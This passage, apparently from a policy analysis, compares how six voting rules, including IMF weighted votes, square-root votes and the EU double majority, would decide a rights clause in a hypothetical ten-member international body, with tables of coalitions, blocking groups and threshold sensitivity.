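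Cutting the membership to ten more than doubles the American share of IMF votes, from 16.5% to 36.6%. It also raises the Jagiellonian threshold for square-root votes to 68.4% under the formula that uses members' actual populations. Słomczyński and Życzkowski got an average of 66.0% for randomly generated bodies of ten, so the roughly 61.5% they and others calculated for the EU would be too low here.

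### Three groups of supporters

Suppose that the clause could attract any of three groups of supporters:

- The wealthy group is the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, with Brazil and South Africa.
- The populous group is India, China, Indonesia and Nigeria, also with Brazil and South Africa.
- The broad group is the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Indonesia.

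In each case, the remaining members vote no and nobody abstains.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Wealthy group | Populous group | Broad group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states | 6 of 10 | 6: passes | 6: passes | 7: passes |
| Two-thirds of states | 7 of 10 | 6: fails | 6: fails | 7: passes |
| IMF votes at 70% | 70% | 77.4%: passes | 28.9%: fails | 92.5%: passes |
| IMF votes at 85% | 85% | 77.4%: fails | 28.9%: fails | 92.5%: passes |
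| Square-root votes | 68.4% | 39.2%: fails | 73.5%: passes | 78.6%: passes |
| EU double majority | 6 states with 65% of the population | 6 states, 20.9%: fails | 6 states, 85.5%: passes | 7 states, 87.9%: passes |

The wealthy and populous groups each have six members, so a rule that counts only states gives the same result whichever group supports the clause. With IMF votes and a 70% threshold, however, the clause passes if the wealthy group supports it and fails if the populous group supports it instead. Square-root votes and the EU's double majority give the opposite results.

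The reversal disappears if the IMF rule requires 85% of the votes, because neither group can then pass the clause. The wealthy group falls 7.6 points short, and China is the only member outside it with enough votes to make up the difference alone. At that threshold, the wealthy members can block the populous group but can't pass a clause without outside votes.

Brazil and South Africa belong to both the wealthy and the populous groups, but their votes matter much more in the populous one. In the wealthy group, the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom have 71.05% of the IMF votes, enough to pass the clause by themselves at the 70% threshold. Under the EU rule, the populous group needs both countries. If South Africa changed sides, only five states would support the clause and it would fail, although those five have 84% of the body's people. Under the square-root rule, the clause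 would still pass without South Africa, with 69.0% of the votes, but not without Brazil.

The seven members of the broad group pass the clause under all six rules, partly because they include the largest member on each measure. The three opponents, Nigeria, Brazil and South Africa, cannot stop it even though they have more than half a billion people between them. They have 12.1% of the population, 21.4% of the square-root votes and 7.5% of the IMF votes.

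### If the body votes on the opposite clause

A failed clause doesn't settle the question. The body might next vote on the opposite clause, which puts the list of rights above local law. If every member switched sides, only the four that opposed the original clause would vote yes.

| Rule | Original clause backed by the wealthy group | Original clause backed by the populous group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states | Original passes | Original passes |
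| Two-thirds of states | Neither passes | Neither passes |
| IMF votes at 70% | Original passes | Opposite passes |
| IMF votes at 85% | Neither passes | Neither passes |
| Square-root votes | Neither passes | Original passes |
| EU double majority | Neither passes | Original passes |

In six of these twelve cases the body adopts no rule on the question, so the developers' own documents would stand. When the populous group supports the original clause and a 70% majority of IMF votes is required, the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, with 14.5% of the body's population, can adopt the opposite clause against the other six.

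That result is close, and it depends on how the body treats basic votes. If the ten members split 5.502% of the votes equally, as the whole IMF membership does, the four would drop from 71.05% to 69.5% and could not pass the opposite clause alone.

### The smallest blocking groups

Ten members voting yes or no can split in 1,024 ways, few enough to check them all. The last column of the table shows the share of these splits that would pass a proposal, which is also the chance of passing if every member voted by tossing a coin.

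| Rule | Smallest group that can block | Divisions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states | Any five members | 386 (37.7%) |
| Two-thirds of states | Any four members | 176 (17.2%) |
| IMF votes at 70% | The United States alone | 232 (22.7%) |
| IMF votes at 85% | The United States alone | 51 (5.0%) |
| Square-root votes at 68.4% | India with either China or the United States | 177 (17.3%) |
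| EU double majority | India or China with any three others | 246 (24.0%) |

In this ten-member body, the United States can block a 70% decision by itself because the other nine members have only 63.4% of the votes. It can't do that at the real IMF. Blocking a 70% decision without the United States takes three members, such as Japan, China and Brazil. At 85%, two can be enough, even if one is small. Japan and South Africa together have 15.06% of the votes, just over the 15% needed.

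Under the square-root rule, no member has a veto. China and the United States together fall less than a tenth of a point short of a blocking group, while India and the United States have slightly more than they need to block. A census revision or a different formula could change either result. The simpler formula, which uses only the number of members, gives a threshold of 67.8%, and India and the United States could not block under it.

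In a body this small, a proposal passes under the EU rule if it has seven votes, or six that include both India and China. A group can block on population only if it has at least four members, so any seven members can pass a proposal, whatever their populations. With six in favour, the four opponents can block if they have more than 35% of the population, and they have that much exactly when they include India or China.

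Because a blocking group needs at least four states, India and China can't block a proposal together, although they have two-thirds of the body's population. If the wealthy group won over Nigeria, it would have seven members and could pass the clause against India, China and Indonesia, which together have 73% of the population. The four-state condition, which stops three large EU states from obstructing the other 24, would let states with 27% of this body's population outvote the rest.

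The rule also gives the eight smaller members equal power. On the rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf index, India and China each have 15.7% of the power, and every other member has 8.6%. South Africa has as much power as the United States, although its population is less than a fifth as large.

The square-root rule comes much closer to its aim. India has 21.9% of the power with 21.5% of the votes, and no member's share of the power differs from its share of the votes by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The rule failed with the four invented states earlier, but it can work fairly well with ten members if the body recalculates the threshold. With IMF votes and a 70% threshold, the United States has 31.4% of the power and Nigeria has 1.1%.

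### Which results are fragile

The next table changes one threshold at a time and leaves everything else as before.

| Change | Effect on the three groups |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states becomes 60% | The wealthy and populous groups now pass the clause |
| Two-thirds of states becomes three-quarters | The broad group now fails |
| IMF threshold of 70% becomes 80% | The wealthy group now fails |
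| IMF threshold of 85% becomes 75% | The wealthy group now passes the clause |
| Square-root threshold of 68.4% becomes 61.5% | None |
| EU population threshold of 65% becomes 50% or 80% | None |
| EU state threshold of 55% becomes 72% | The populous and broad groups now fail |
| EU minimum blocking group of four becomes five | The wealthy group now passes the clause |

The populous group's failure under IMF votes and the wealthy group's failure under square-root votes are the most robust results. In each case the group has less than 40% of the votes, so it would fail at any threshold of half or more. The populous group's success under the square-root rule is also fairly robust, since it would hold at any threshold up to about 73%.

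The results for the state counts are the most fragile because, with ten members, support jumps from 60% to 70% with a single vote. A three-fifths threshold instead of two-thirds would let both six-member groups pass the clause, while a three-quarters threshold would stop even the broad group. In a body of 193, moving from three-fifths to two-thirds would require 13 more votes, which would make passage harder without changing who could ever win.

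The broad group's win under every rule also depends on who drafts the clause. If governments wrote it themselves, the closer model would be the Council of the EU's 72% rule, which would require eight of the ten members. The broad group has seven, so it would lose. The four-state condition doesn't apply to this version of the rule, so India could block any proposal with one partner of any size.

The minimum size of a blocking group matters just as much. The EU's formula for votes in which only some states take part would set the minimum at three here, one more than the two members, India and China, that together can exceed 35% of the population. India or China could then block with any two partners, and the wealthy group could no longer pass the clause by winning over Nigeria. With a minimum of five, the wealthy group wouldn't need Nigeria, because any six members could pass anything. Designers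 who copied the EU's percentages without thinking carefully about this minimum could end up with a rule in which population hardly counts.

Abstentions can also change the result. If Brazil abstains instead of joining the populous group, the clause still passes by a simple majority of five to four when the body counts only votes cast. It fails under the EU rule, which treats Brazil's abstention as a vote against, and under the square-root rule, where the remaining five have 65.3% of all votes. If Indonesia abstains instead of joining the broad group, the clause gets six of the nine votes cast, exactly two-thirds, but the support of only 60% of the membership.

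The IMF's practice of voting in groups would also make a difference. Of the ten countries, the United States, Japan, China, Germany and the United Kingdom each have their own director. Each of the other five shares a director with countries in its group. The IMF lists Indonesia in a group of 12 countries with 211,756 votes, more than four times Indonesia's own total, and Nigeria in a group of 14 with 70,699.

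If each of the ten cast its whole group's votes, the wealthy group's share would fall from 77.4% to 71.5%, still just enough to pass a decision at 70%. The populous group's share would rise from 28.9% to 38.0%. The United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom would have 62.0%, so they could no longer pass a decision at 70% on their own. Most of Indonesia's added votes would come from countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, which might disagree with it about the clause.

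### From ten members to 193

The ten members have about 52% of the world's people and 45% of the IMF's votes, but only 5% of the seats in the UN General Assembly. If every country were a member of the body, none of the three groups could pass the clause alone under any of these rules. The table shows each group's share of the total and which rules would still let it block a proposal. The shares of square-root votes are approximate.

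| | Wealthy group | Populous group | Broad group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, out of 193 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| World population | 11% | 45% | 46% |
| Square-root votes | 8% | 16% | 17% |
| All IMF votes | 34.8% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Rules under which it could block | IMF votes at 70% and 85% | EU double majority | IMF votes at 70% and 85%, EU double majority |

Among the ten, the wealthy group can pass the clause at 70% of IMF votes, but in the full IMF it has half the votes it needs. The populous group can block an 85% decision among the ten but falls two points short in the full IMF. Under the square-root rule, the populous group wins outright among the ten but has too few votes even to block in the full membership. The Jagiellonian threshold also falls from 68.4% to 55.5%, and the four states in the EU's condition make up 2% of the members instead of 40%.

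The ten-member test also leaves out small states. South Africa, its least populous member, is among the 25 most populous countries in the world. The 97 least populous UN members together have fewer people than Indonesia, yet under one state, one vote they could pass a decision that all ten governments in the test opposed. Leaving them out makes equal votes look much less favourable to small states than they are and hides most of the effect of basic votes.

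A ten-member example also cannot show how a large body would divide. With 193 states there are far too many possible coalitions to list, and most of them would never form. The outcome would depend on whether regional organisations voted as blocks, how many governments abstained and what small states received for their support. When the General Assembly's committee voted on Russia's AI draft, enough states abstained to have reversed the result. In the ten-member example, each member's position is fixed in advance, so nobody is left to persuade.

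The results also depend on which ten states are chosen. Replacing South Africa and Nigeria with France and Canada, for example, would raise the wealthy members' share of the IMF votes and also give them a majority of the states. The equity proposal could not be tested on these ten because only four of them, the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, are among its nine founders.
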